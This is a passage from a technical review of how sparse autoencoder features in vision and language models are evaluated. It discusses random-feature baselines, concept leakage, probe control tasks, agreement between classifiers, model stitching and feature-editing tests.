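where $k$ is the number of active features. The class with the highest score is the prediction, so there is no separate classifier to train. For ordinary SAEs, Stępień and colleagues filled in M afterwards, by measuring how much more often each feature is active for a class than for pictures overall. They trained each kind of SAE five times. The three versions of ClasSAE differ in how they enforce sparsity and how the training signal reaches the encoder.

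| SAE | Labels during SAE training | Variance explained | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with a penalty) | None | 0.899 | 0.760 | 0.757 |
| JumpReLU | None | 0.986 | 0.678 | 0.682 |
| TopK | None | 0.970 | 0.611 | 0.607 |
| BatchTopK | None | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| ClasSAE, soft gradient | True | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| ClasSAE, hard selection | True | 0.910 | 0.789 | 0.787 |
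| ClasSAE, penalty only | True | 0.864 | 0.799 | 0.796 |
| ClasSAE, soft gradient | Shuffled | 0.977 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

The standard SAE beats the soft-gradient version of ClasSAE by about a point on both accuracy and macro F1, even though it learned its features without labels. The other two versions of ClasSAE beat the standard SAE by three to four points. Stępień and colleagues suggest that reconstruction and class separation compete for the SAE's capacity. The three versions of ClasSAE fit that explanation, since those that reconstruct worse classify better. The ordinary SAEs don't show a consistent pattern, since JumpReLU has the best reconstruction of all and also classifies better than TopK.

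BatchTopK, which picks the strongest activations across a whole batch of pictures, scores barely above chance despite explaining 97% of the variance. Its features must be more informative than that score suggests, because removing just 20 of them in another of the paper's experiments sharply hurt a separate classifier's performance, mainly on the targeted class. The rule of counting active features must be failing for this SAE, and a trained linear probe would presumably do far better. The accuracies in the table therefore depend on that rule as well as on the features.

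The shuffled-label control repeats the training with the class labels randomly permuted. Its accuracy of 0.001 is exactly chance for 1,000 classes, so the extra training doesn't produce a good score without real class information. This is a sound check for errors, but without errors, any classifier trained on shuffled labels should fail on new pictures. The result doesn't show whether the control's features still contain class information. A probe trained on those features with the true labels would test that.

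The comparison also lacks a linear classifier on the dense embeddings. Zhang and colleagues got 85.2% on ImageNet by training one on the 336-pixel version of the same CLIP model, compared with 79.9% for the best ClasSAE. If the two versions of CLIP are similar, training the SAE with labels has not closed the gap with dense embeddings under this scoring rule. The decoder still has to rebuild CLIP's embeddings, but the labels push the features towards ImageNet's classes, so a close match between features and classes may reflect the labels more than how CLIP organises pictures.

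## Would random or meaningless features score as well?

A trained probe can classify accurately from meaningless features if it has enough of them. LLaVA-Gemma's score of 0.83 came from a classifier with 16,384 features, so some of that score may reflect the number of features rather than what the SAE had learned. Experiments with partly random SAEs, irrelevant concepts and nonsense words in CLIP's prompts suggest that the number of features could account for a large part of the score.

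### Why random features can support an accurate classifier

Suppose an encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix $W$ whose k rows contain random Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance 1/k. Squared distances between activations then stay the same on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx - Wy\|^2 = \|x - y\|^2$$

For any one pair, the relative standard deviation with $k$ features is $\sqrt{2/k}$, which is 1.1% for 16,384 features. If the pictures of a class formed a separate group before, they still do afterwards.

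Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a related result about classifiers. Let $w \cdot x + b$ be any linear classifier on embeddings of width d. The best linear classifier on k random projections of the embedding approximates it with an expected squared error of at most

$$E(k) \le \begin{cases} \lambda_{max}\left(1 - \dfrac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2, & k < d \\ 0, & k \ge d \end{cases}$$

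where $\lambda_{max}$ is the variance of the embeddings along their most variable direction. For a CLIP embedding with 512 numbers, 512 random projections are enough to reproduce every linear classifier exactly.

The theorem doesn't cover an activation function, but even one-bit features keep a lot of information. If each feature records only which side of a random plane through zero a vector lies on, two vectors 30° apart differ on average in a sixth of the features, or about 2,731 of 16,384, with a standard deviation of 48. At 33° the expected number is 3,004, so the two angles are easy to distinguish from the bits.

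Random directions followed by a ReLU can also separate classes that no straight line can. Take the otters and cats from the earlier example, and suppose a random draw gives the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.9, −0.4):

| Picture | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter at (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Otter at (−1, −1) | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Cat at (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat at (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

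The rule "otter if the sum exceeds 1" classifies all four pictures correctly, although neither direction describes an animal. Two random directions often fail, for instance if they point the same way. With thousands of random directions, some combination almost certainly works, and training the probe on labelled pictures can find it.

Sparsity limits what random features can do. If 160 features are active on a vector of 2,304 numbers, their values give 160 equations for 2,304 unknowns. The inactive features narrow the possibilities somewhat, but simple algebra can no longer recover the vector.

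### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well an SAE performs when part of it stays random. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens of web text, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** The directions that features add to the reconstruction are random and never change. The encoder learns as usual.
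- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can turn during training, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** Random weights determine which inputs each feature responds to. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.

They drew the random directions either uniformly or from a distribution matched to the covariance of real activations, which favours directions with high variance. The table gives averages over three training runs of BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features. In sparse probing, a linear classifier tells two groups of texts apart using only the one or five features that differ most between them, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

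| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder, uniform | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
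| Frozen encoder, matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

An SAE with its decoder frozen at uniformly random directions explains half as much variance as the trained SAE, but its best single feature reaches 93% of the trained SAE's probing accuracy, or 76% after subtracting chance accuracy from both.

However, a probe reads the encoder's output, and the encoder in this version was trained on 500 million tokens. The version with a frozen encoder is closer to random features. With uniform directions, a probe using one of its features keeps 62% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, and a probe using five keeps 66%. Much of the probing score therefore doesn't require a trained encoder, but the trained SAE still scores higher.

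The soft-frozen version is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting with a similarity of at least 0.8 to any particular meaningful one. But a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point. Unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows a lot of learning. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers this maximum to 0.31. Under that limit, the single-feature probing score was 0.637 and the editing score was 0.681, so most of the performance remained.

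No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matches trained SAEs on every measure, so their claim that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" is too strong. Among the baselines, the frozen decoder has the best probing score and the soft-frozen decoder has the best editing score. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 single-feature probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods and not a verdict against SAEs, and the results support that narrower conclusion.

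Korznikov and colleagues argue that a single random feature can be informative because an SAE has tens of thousands of features, and some will match a concept by chance. How closely the best one matches depends on how unevenly the activations vary across directions. If they varied equally in all 2,304 directions, the best of 73,728 random projections would have a correlation of only about 0.09 with a given concept's direction. If that direction held 10% of the variance, the best correlation would be about 0.8 before any thresholding. Some vision models, including DINOv2, have very uneven activations, so random features could work well in them for concepts that lie along the directions with the most variance.

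Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations well even when most of its features are wrong, at least on artificial data.

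For their comparison on CLIP, they took trained SAEs from *Prisma* for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of ViT-B/32 and made copies with random weights. They then displayed ImageNet pictures at several levels of activation for features active on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer common theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison didn't measure classification, so it doesn't show how accurate a probe on the random features would be.

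### Random models and the replies to them

An SAE can also be fully trained on a random model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that SAEs gave similar interpretability and reconstruction scores for trained and random language models. The conference version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits this finding to "many settings".

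According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, researchers including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks considered the findings valid but partly a product of the automated method for describing features. The commenter was also unsurprised that SAEs learn features of the data more than of the model. This matters for LLaVA-type models because CLIP organises the image before the language model receives it, so even a language model with random weights might preserve enough of that organisation for an SAE to find features that fit the picture.

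### Irrelevant concepts that still predict the class

Concept bottleneck models, which classify using only scores on named concepts, have a similar problem. A concept's score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. High accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily show that the named concepts explain the model's answers.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that a network's concept predictions can help classify images even when the concepts appear in none of them. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives, so the true answer to both concepts was always no. They first trained one network to predict the two concepts, without telling it which digits were odd. They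 then trained a second network to predict odd or even from the first network's two outputs. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The extra accuracy comes from small differences in the first network's outputs. Each output depends on how far a picture is from the network's boundary for that concept, and this distance varies with the shape of the digit. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the pictures varied most. That direction alone predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy.

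Mahinpei and colleagues then replaced the named concepts with random planes through the space of pixel values, so each concept indicated only which side of a plane a picture was on. The table gives accuracy at classifying the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 as odd or even. "Hard" concepts are yes-or-no values, and "soft" ones are a network's graded predictions of them. A network that received the pixels directly scored 99%.

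| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

These figures probably understate how well random concepts can perform. The researchers drew every coefficient between 0 and 1, so any two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and all of them must have measured mainly the total amount of ink.

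Hard (yes-or-no) concepts stop leakage when their true values are unrelated to the class. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), accuracy with uninformative concepts was high for soft values and fell to about 0.5 for hard ones. Random planes differ because they divide the pictures themselves, so even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about the picture. Binarised SAE features divide activations in much the same way, so binarising LLaVA-Gemma's features offers little protection against leakage, given that the classifier received 16,384 bits.

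Training the concepts and the classifier together can make leakage worse. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that models often encode extra information in their concepts to improve accuracy on the task. Its example has two concepts and a label that is positive if either is present. A soft score for the first concept could rise slightly whenever the second is present, but a strict yes-or-no value could not. Ordinary SAEs are trained without class labels, so their training doesn't reward this, but the digits show that leakage can happen anyway.

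Researchers still debate whether leakage is always bad, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) indicates. Mahinpei and colleagues themselves saw a use for it, since the list of concepts may be incomplete if soft concepts predict a class much better than hard ones. Leaked information is as good as any other for a practitioner who only needs accuracy, but it becomes a problem when someone offers the concept names as the explanation.

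### Random words in CLIP's prompts

Meaningless text can improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy as much as a sensible description. One way to improve it is to ask a language model for visual details of each class, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, and add them to the prompt. CLIP then averages the image's similarity to all the prompts for a class. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the details with random words and strings of characters. These are average accuracies on eight datasets with ViT-B/32:

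| Text added to the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| Details written by GPT-3 | 58.56% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3's details, swapped between classes | 55.03% |
| A broad category, such as "food" | 58.96% |
| Broad category and random text | 59.47% |
| Broad category, random text and GPT-3's details | 60.21% |

Adding random text to the prompts gave the same gain as adding GPT-3's details, so the meaning of those details contributed little, and most of the gain probably came from averaging over several prompts. The experiment doesn't show that CLIP can classify with meaningless text, because every prompt still included the class name.

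The meaning of the text still affects CLIP's accuracy. Swapping the details between classes made accuracy lower than using no details. Adding broad categories helped by clarifying ambiguous names such as "boxer", which could mean an athlete or a dog. On satellite images, adding "land use" raised accuracy from 40.78% to 48.86%. Without the random-text control, GPT-3's gain of 1.2 points would have looked like evidence that CLIP was using the descriptions.

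### Limiting the number of concepts

Srivastava and colleagues proved that enough random concepts can reproduce any linear classifier, so accuracy with an unlimited number of concepts doesn't show that the concepts are meaningful. They therefore proposed comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight in a class score. At an NEC of 5, each class depends on an average of five concepts, even if the model has thousands in total.

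Their own model, VLG-CBM, is also designed to make each concept match the picture. An object detector first marks where concepts appear in the training images, and the concept layer is trained on those marks. Concepts the detector never finds, which often aren't visual, are dropped. At an NEC of 5, VLG-CBM beat earlier methods by 4.27 to 51.09 points on five datasets. When Srivastava and colleagues averaged accuracy over several NEC values, its smallest lead was only 0.45 points. Some methods evidently need many concepts to do well.

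Limiting NEC does not remove leakage, because five soft scores can still contain information that their names don't describe. It also doesn't account for how many candidate features the researcher searched. Picking the best five of 16,384 random features creates far more opportunities for a high score by chance than drawing five at random, so a random control needs the same selection procedure as the features being tested.

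### Control tasks and selectivity

The controls so far replace the features. Another kind keeps the features and replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed it for probes on language models. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. The measure is

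$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task, but it let the probe memorise far more.

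Selectivity also distinguished a trained model from an untrained one with nearly the same accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors, but its selectivity was 31.4 points on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe apparently relied more on word identity in the untrained network.

Control tasks also have weaknesses. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from a language model scored 74.48% on the control task, which would make it the least selective probe compared. The paper's other test suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether performance on random labels reflects only the probe's capacity, since the model being probed may also contribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still presents control tasks as a check on overly powerful probes.

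More recent controls are more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed whether states from a model's written reasoning could help it answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To check this, one control shuffled the true labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC (the AUC used for the text probes earlier) for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For pictures, a similar control could shuffle labels among images with the same dominant colour, to test whether a dolphin probe detects more than blue water.

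Hewitt and Liang's method needs adapting for CIFAR-100. Pictures don't recur between training and test sets as words do, so giving each picture a random label would only check for errors, as ClasSAE's shuffled control did. Randomly renaming the 100 classes wouldn't help either, because a linear probe can learn any set of names equally well. A better version would have the probe predict which of the dataset's 20 broad categories, such as aquatic mammals, a picture belongs to. Each category contains five classes, so the control would use random groups of five classes. High selectivity would mean that the features place related classes close together.

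### When accuracy does say something about the features

High recovery is most convincing as evidence about features when only a few are used. In the digit experiment, two hard random concepts scored 34 points below the network that used the pixels. With 100 soft random concepts, the gap was less than seven points, so even perfect concepts could hardly have stood out. If a few trained features score far above the same number of random ones, the number of inputs can't explain the difference. The frozen-encoder results include a modest example, in which probing accuracy with the best five features was 12 points higher for the trained SAE than with a uniformly random encoder.

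Names strengthen the case that features are meaningful if researchers fix the names before looking at the class labels, because each name is then a prediction that could fail. In Rao and colleagues' Waterbirds classifier, the names indicated which concepts to keep to raise accuracy, which arbitrary names could not have done. So accuracy is informative about features when the feature budget is small, the names are fixed in advance and it is well above the accuracy of a random control. Chen and colleagues' score does not yet meet any of these conditions.

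### Controls for the LLaVA result

Four inexpensive controls would show how much of the 0.83 depends on what the SAE had learned.

| Control | How to run it | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Random SAE | Draw the encoder weights at random, set each threshold so that the feature is active as often as a trained one, and keep the pooling and classifier | Whether the learned directions matter |
| Pooled dense activations | Train the same classifier on the average activation over the 576 image tokens | Whether the classes were already easy to read without the SAE |
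| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the labels across all pictures before splitting them into training and test sets | Whether test pictures have slipped into the training set, if the score exceeds 1% |
| Fixed feature budget | Allow each class 5, 20 or 100 features, chosen on training pictures only, for both the trained and the random SAE | Whether a few trained features beat a few random ones |

The random SAE is the most important of these controls, and it needs several random draws with both uniform and matched directions. The top-N setting that Chen and colleagues used can't replace a feature budget, because it applies to each token separately.

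*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a convenient way to report the comparison. It repeated a shuffled-label control ten times and calculated the share of the control's error that the real probe avoided:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the real probe}}{\text{error of the control}}$$

The same ratio works with a random SAE as the control. If random features scored 0.75 on CIFAR-100, the trained SAE, at 0.83, would remove 32% of their error, compared with 72% if they scored 0.40. A random score above 0.80 seems possible with this many features summed over 576 tokens. The trained SAE's score would then be almost no evidence that its features are meaningful, though this wouldn't prove that they are meaningless.

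## Do equal scores mean the same decisions for the same reasons?

Even if LLaVA-Gemma's features scored far above random ones, the feature classifier and the vision transformer might classify the same pictures differently, or give the same answers using different information. Accuracy and macro F1 don't measure either difference.

### How far two accurate classifiers can disagree

Agreement is the share of inputs on which two classifiers give the same answer, right or wrong. Their accuracies, $a$ and $b$, set limits on it. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements, $D$, can't exceed the sum of their error rates. They must disagree wherever only one is right, and that happens on at least $|a-b|$ of the pictures. Therefore

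$$|a-b| \;\le\; D \;\le\; \min\big(1,\ (1-a)+(1-b)\big)$$

With accuracies of 85% and 83%, the classifiers may disagree on as few as 2% of pictures or as many as 32%. The table shows both extremes for 100 pictures, and the case in which the classifiers' errors are unrelated.

| Number of pictures | Fewest disagreements | Unrelated errors | Most disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 83 | 71 | 68 |
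| Only the vision transformer right | 2 | 14 | 17 |
| Only the feature classifier right | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Different answers | 2 | 26–29 | 32 |

The raw recovery ratio is 97.6% in all three columns. Unrelated errors bring the disagreement close to its maximum. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so the disagreement for LLaVA-Gemma is probably below 26%, but Chen and colleagues did not report it.

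The pictures that the original model gets wrong are the most informative. When both classifiers are right, the picture's true class is enough to explain their agreement. When both choose the same wrong label, that is stronger evidence of a common process, because each CIFAR-100 picture has 99 possible wrong labels. It isn't proof, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a dolphin for a whale than for a skyscraper.

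### Students that score well but answer differently

Research on knowledge distillation has studied the difference between accuracy and agreement in detail. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an already trained "teacher". Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often the two gave the same top answer. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their probabilities:

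$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for class $j$. The divergence is zero only if all the probabilities match, so it also detects changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same.

On handwritten digits, a small student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test pictures once it had enough training examples. Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100. The teacher and student there were both ResNet-20s, a small convolutional network, so the student could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. The teacher was 70.5% accurate, and the student agreed with it on only 77.2% of test pictures. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training pictures only from 79% to 83%. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the student started from a mixture of 37.5% teacher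 weights and 62.5% random weights, which shows that training from random weights had failed to find a solution the network could represent.

Closer agreement did not always improve accuracy. When Stanton and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-56, on more artificial pictures, it agreed more often with a teacher of the same architecture but became less accurate. With few artificial pictures, it had been more accurate than the teacher, so it must have classified some pictures differently.

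Later results on the link between agreement and accuracy are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong correlation between agreement and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, although agreement never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance in language models.

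Agreement also needs a control, because two accurate classifiers often agree even if they are unrelated. A model with 95% accuracy must agree with any model with 75% accuracy on at least 70% of pictures. Stanton and colleagues therefore trained another student the same way from an unrelated teacher and measured its agreement with the original teacher. Such students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own student did. For LLaVA-Gemma, the corresponding control would be a classifier of similar accuracy built on an unrelated vision model. If that classifier agreed with the vision transformer as often as the feature classifier did, the feature classifier's agreement would not be evidence of a special connection between the features and the transformer.

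### How often reconstructions change a vision model's answers

Few papers on vision SAEs report agreement. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) report it for Matryoshka SAEs in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet, then compared its answers on the original embeddings with its answers on the SAE reconstructions. The classifier stayed the same, so this is substitution at CLIP's output. The SAEs had eight times as many features as the embedding has dimensions.

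| SAE | Features at zero | Variance unexplained | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 55.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 64.9% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 74.8% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on few features | 82.9% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| TopK, k = 256 | 90.0% | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 95.0% | 17.2% | 93.0% |

Agreement is high throughout, but most of these codes are hardly sparse. Even in the last row, 5% of the features are active. That is over 200 features in the smallest SAE of this kind that Zaigrajew and colleagues trained, so the evaluation probably didn't enforce the limit of 64. The pictures also came from ImageNet's training set, which the classifier was trained on, so it may be more confident on them than on new ones. That would make its answers harder to change.

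The KL divergence varied widely between pictures, with a standard deviation larger than its average for every SAE in the table. Since the divergence can't be negative, the predictions for a minority of pictures must have changed far more than the rest.

Replacing more of the model changes more answers. When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the patch tokens' MLPs with transcoders in layers 10 and 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/32, 2.5% of the predictions on CIFAR-100 changed. Replacing the MLPs in all layers changed 35.2%. If the reported 10.5-point drop in accuracy comes from the same transcoders, about 25 in every 100 predictions changed without adding to the net loss. Some changed from wrong to right and offset changes from right to wrong, and others changed from one wrong answer to another.

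The loss can even improve while the model's output moves away from the original. *Prisma*, by Joseph and colleagues, gives the following results for SAEs with 64 active features that replaced only the class token of ViT-B/32. The last column appears to be the cosine similarity between CLIP's final output with and without the reconstruction.

| Layer | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Similarity to original output |
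|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 100.00% | 0.99995 |
| 7 | 90% | 100.03% | 0.998 |
| 9 | 85% | 100.43% | 0.989 |
| 10 | 86% | 101.19% | 0.979 |
| 11 | 84% | 102.97% | 0.949 |

Recovery is highest at layer 11, where the output changed most. A similarity of 0.949 corresponds to an angle of about 18°. Finding out whether a shift of that size changes CLIP's answers would require checking whether the answers agree on individual pictures.

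### When a network works on the wrong information

Two systems can also agree on every picture even if they use different clues, when those clues happen to occur together. Model stitching gives clear examples. A researcher joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) with a small linear layer called a stitch. Both networks stay frozen while the stitch is trained on labelled data. When the combination is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, researchers have often concluded that the two networks represent similar information.

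Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested this conclusion with networks they knew to be different. One sender had learned to classify plain coloured images with no digit in them. The receiver had learned to classify grey handwritten digits and had never needed colour. The researchers trained and tested the stitch on the coloured images, with each colour standing for a class. The combined network reached 100% accuracy at every layer they tried, although the images contained no information about shape. The receiver alone reached 99.0% on its own digits.

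They also stitched networks trained on more realistic data. The table gives accuracy when the stitch is just before the receiver's final classifier. "Stylised" pictures keep an object's shape but replace its texture. The birdsong network classifies images of sound recordings.

| Sender | Receiver | Stitched | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylised ImageNet | ImageNet | 49.2% | 76.1% |
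| Ten ImageNet classes | Birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random clusters of numbers | ImageNet | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues made the random clusters without a sender network, by drawing one random vector per class and adding noise to produce examples. The baseline is usually the receiver's accuracy on its own task. That task differs from the one used for the stitched score, but the baseline shows how well the receiver normally works.

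High accuracy at this position shows only that a linear probe could separate the sender's classes, because a linear stitch followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier. Earlier positions are a stricter test because the receiver's non-linear layers remain in place. The random clusters reached only about 4% to 5% accuracy at the first two positions, but 96.6% at the third.

Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering, and stitching accuracy did fall when they added more noise to the random clusters. Suppose the sender's average activation for class $k$ is $m_k$, and the receiver assigns the activation $r_k$ to that class. If the vectors $m_k$ are linearly independent, some matrix $A$ satisfies $A m_k = r_k$ for every class, whatever the vectors represent. In the toy example, the original head answers "otter" when the second coordinate exceeds 0.5, and typical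 activations are (3, 1) for otters and (3, 0.2) for cats. Let a sender that detects only background colour give (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for red. Then

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns every blue picture into a typical otter and every red one into a typical cat. If all the otters in the data appear on blue backgrounds, the head gets them all right.

This problem is less of a concern for plain substitution than for methods that fit a new mapping with labels. An SAE trains without labels, so its training doesn't reward turning a representation of blue into one of otter. Computing Yeh and colleagues' completeness score involves training a mapping from concept scores back into the model, so it has much the same weakness as a stitching layer. LLaVA's connector is also a learned mapping between two networks, so its success doesn't prove that CLIP and the language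 model represent pictures in the same way.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) responds that the problem is how researchers usually train the stitch. Standard stitching ignores the networks' invariances, which are the changes to a picture that don't affect their responses. A digit classifier, for instance, may be invariant to background colour. Matching only the final output is too lenient, but matching every detail at the stitch is too strict because later layers may ignore some of the differences. The paper instead trains the stitched network to match the receiver's activations from the stitch up to the layer before the output. Researchers could check SAEs similarly by comparing all later layers after substitution, as well as the final answer.

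### Sufficiency, necessity and edits

Faithfulness requires more than a good score. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) proposed tests of whether the reconstruction is enough for the model to do a task, whether the model needs it, and whether changing a few features changes the output as expected. They used GPT-2 Small on a task where the model should complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary".

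*SAGE* (2024) writes the scores for the first two tests as

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{|L_s - L_m|}{|L_c - L_m|}, \qquad \text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_n - L_m|}{|L_c - L_m|}$$

Here $L_c$ is the intact model's performance and $L_m$ is its performance when the average activation replaces every activation. For $L_s$, the model runs on the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. For $L_n$, it runs on $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}] + (x - \hat{x})$, which keeps the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct and replaces the reconstruction with its average. Sufficiency is a floor-corrected recovery ratio, so it depends on the floor. Because it uses absolute values, a reconstruction that performs worse than the floor still gets a positive score.

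The toy SAE fails both tests if accuracy is the measure. Given the SAE's reconstructions, the head classifies both animals as cats, so accuracy is 50%. Given the average activation, (3, 0.6), it classifies both as otters, so accuracy is also 50%. Sufficiency is therefore zero. The necessity test adds the average reconstruction, (2.4, 0.2), to the SAE's errors, which are (0.6, 0.6) for the otter and (0.6, 0.2) for the cat. The sums are (3, 0.8) and (3, 0.4), which the head classifies correctly. Necessity is also zero, because the model can do the whole task with what the SAE left out.

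Even perfect scores on both tests would not validate the individual features. The toy reconstruction of the otter, (2.4, 0.4), can be described as 2.4 units of fur plus 0.4 units of water, or as 1.4 units of a "furry and wet" direction, (1, 1), plus 1.0 unit of a "furry and dry" direction, (1, −1). Later layers receive the same vector either way, so substitution scores cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat a poor result as a fundamental failure, but a good one as evidence only about the dictionary of features as a whole.

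Edits can distinguish the descriptions, because removing the water feature leaves the fur unchanged, while removing "furry and wet" changes both. In the GPT-2 experiments, Makelov and colleagues replaced features to change one attribute of a sentence, such as the recipient's name. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as when they inserted the activation from a sentence that really had that attribute. With features built from labels, swapping a single feature gave the same answer over 80% of the time. With SAEs trained on the task, they could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient's name, but they had to change more features. With SAEs trained on general web text, they often had to change 32 or more, and they could control the model about as well as with SAEs that were trained on the task but had random, frozen decoder directions.

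### Editing features in vision models

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to pictures. They encode an activation, change one feature, decode the result and add the original reconstruction error back. If $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, these steps reduce to

$$x' = x + (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

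The error cancels out, so the edit only moves the activation along one direction.

Stevens and colleagues used an SAE with 24,576 features on layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16. When they selected a blue jay's wing, the SAE returned a feature whose strongest examples showed blue feathers. Suppressing that feature changed the predicted species from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also suppressed a sand feature in DINOv2 throughout a beach picture. A classifier that labels each part of a picture then changed "sand" to "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

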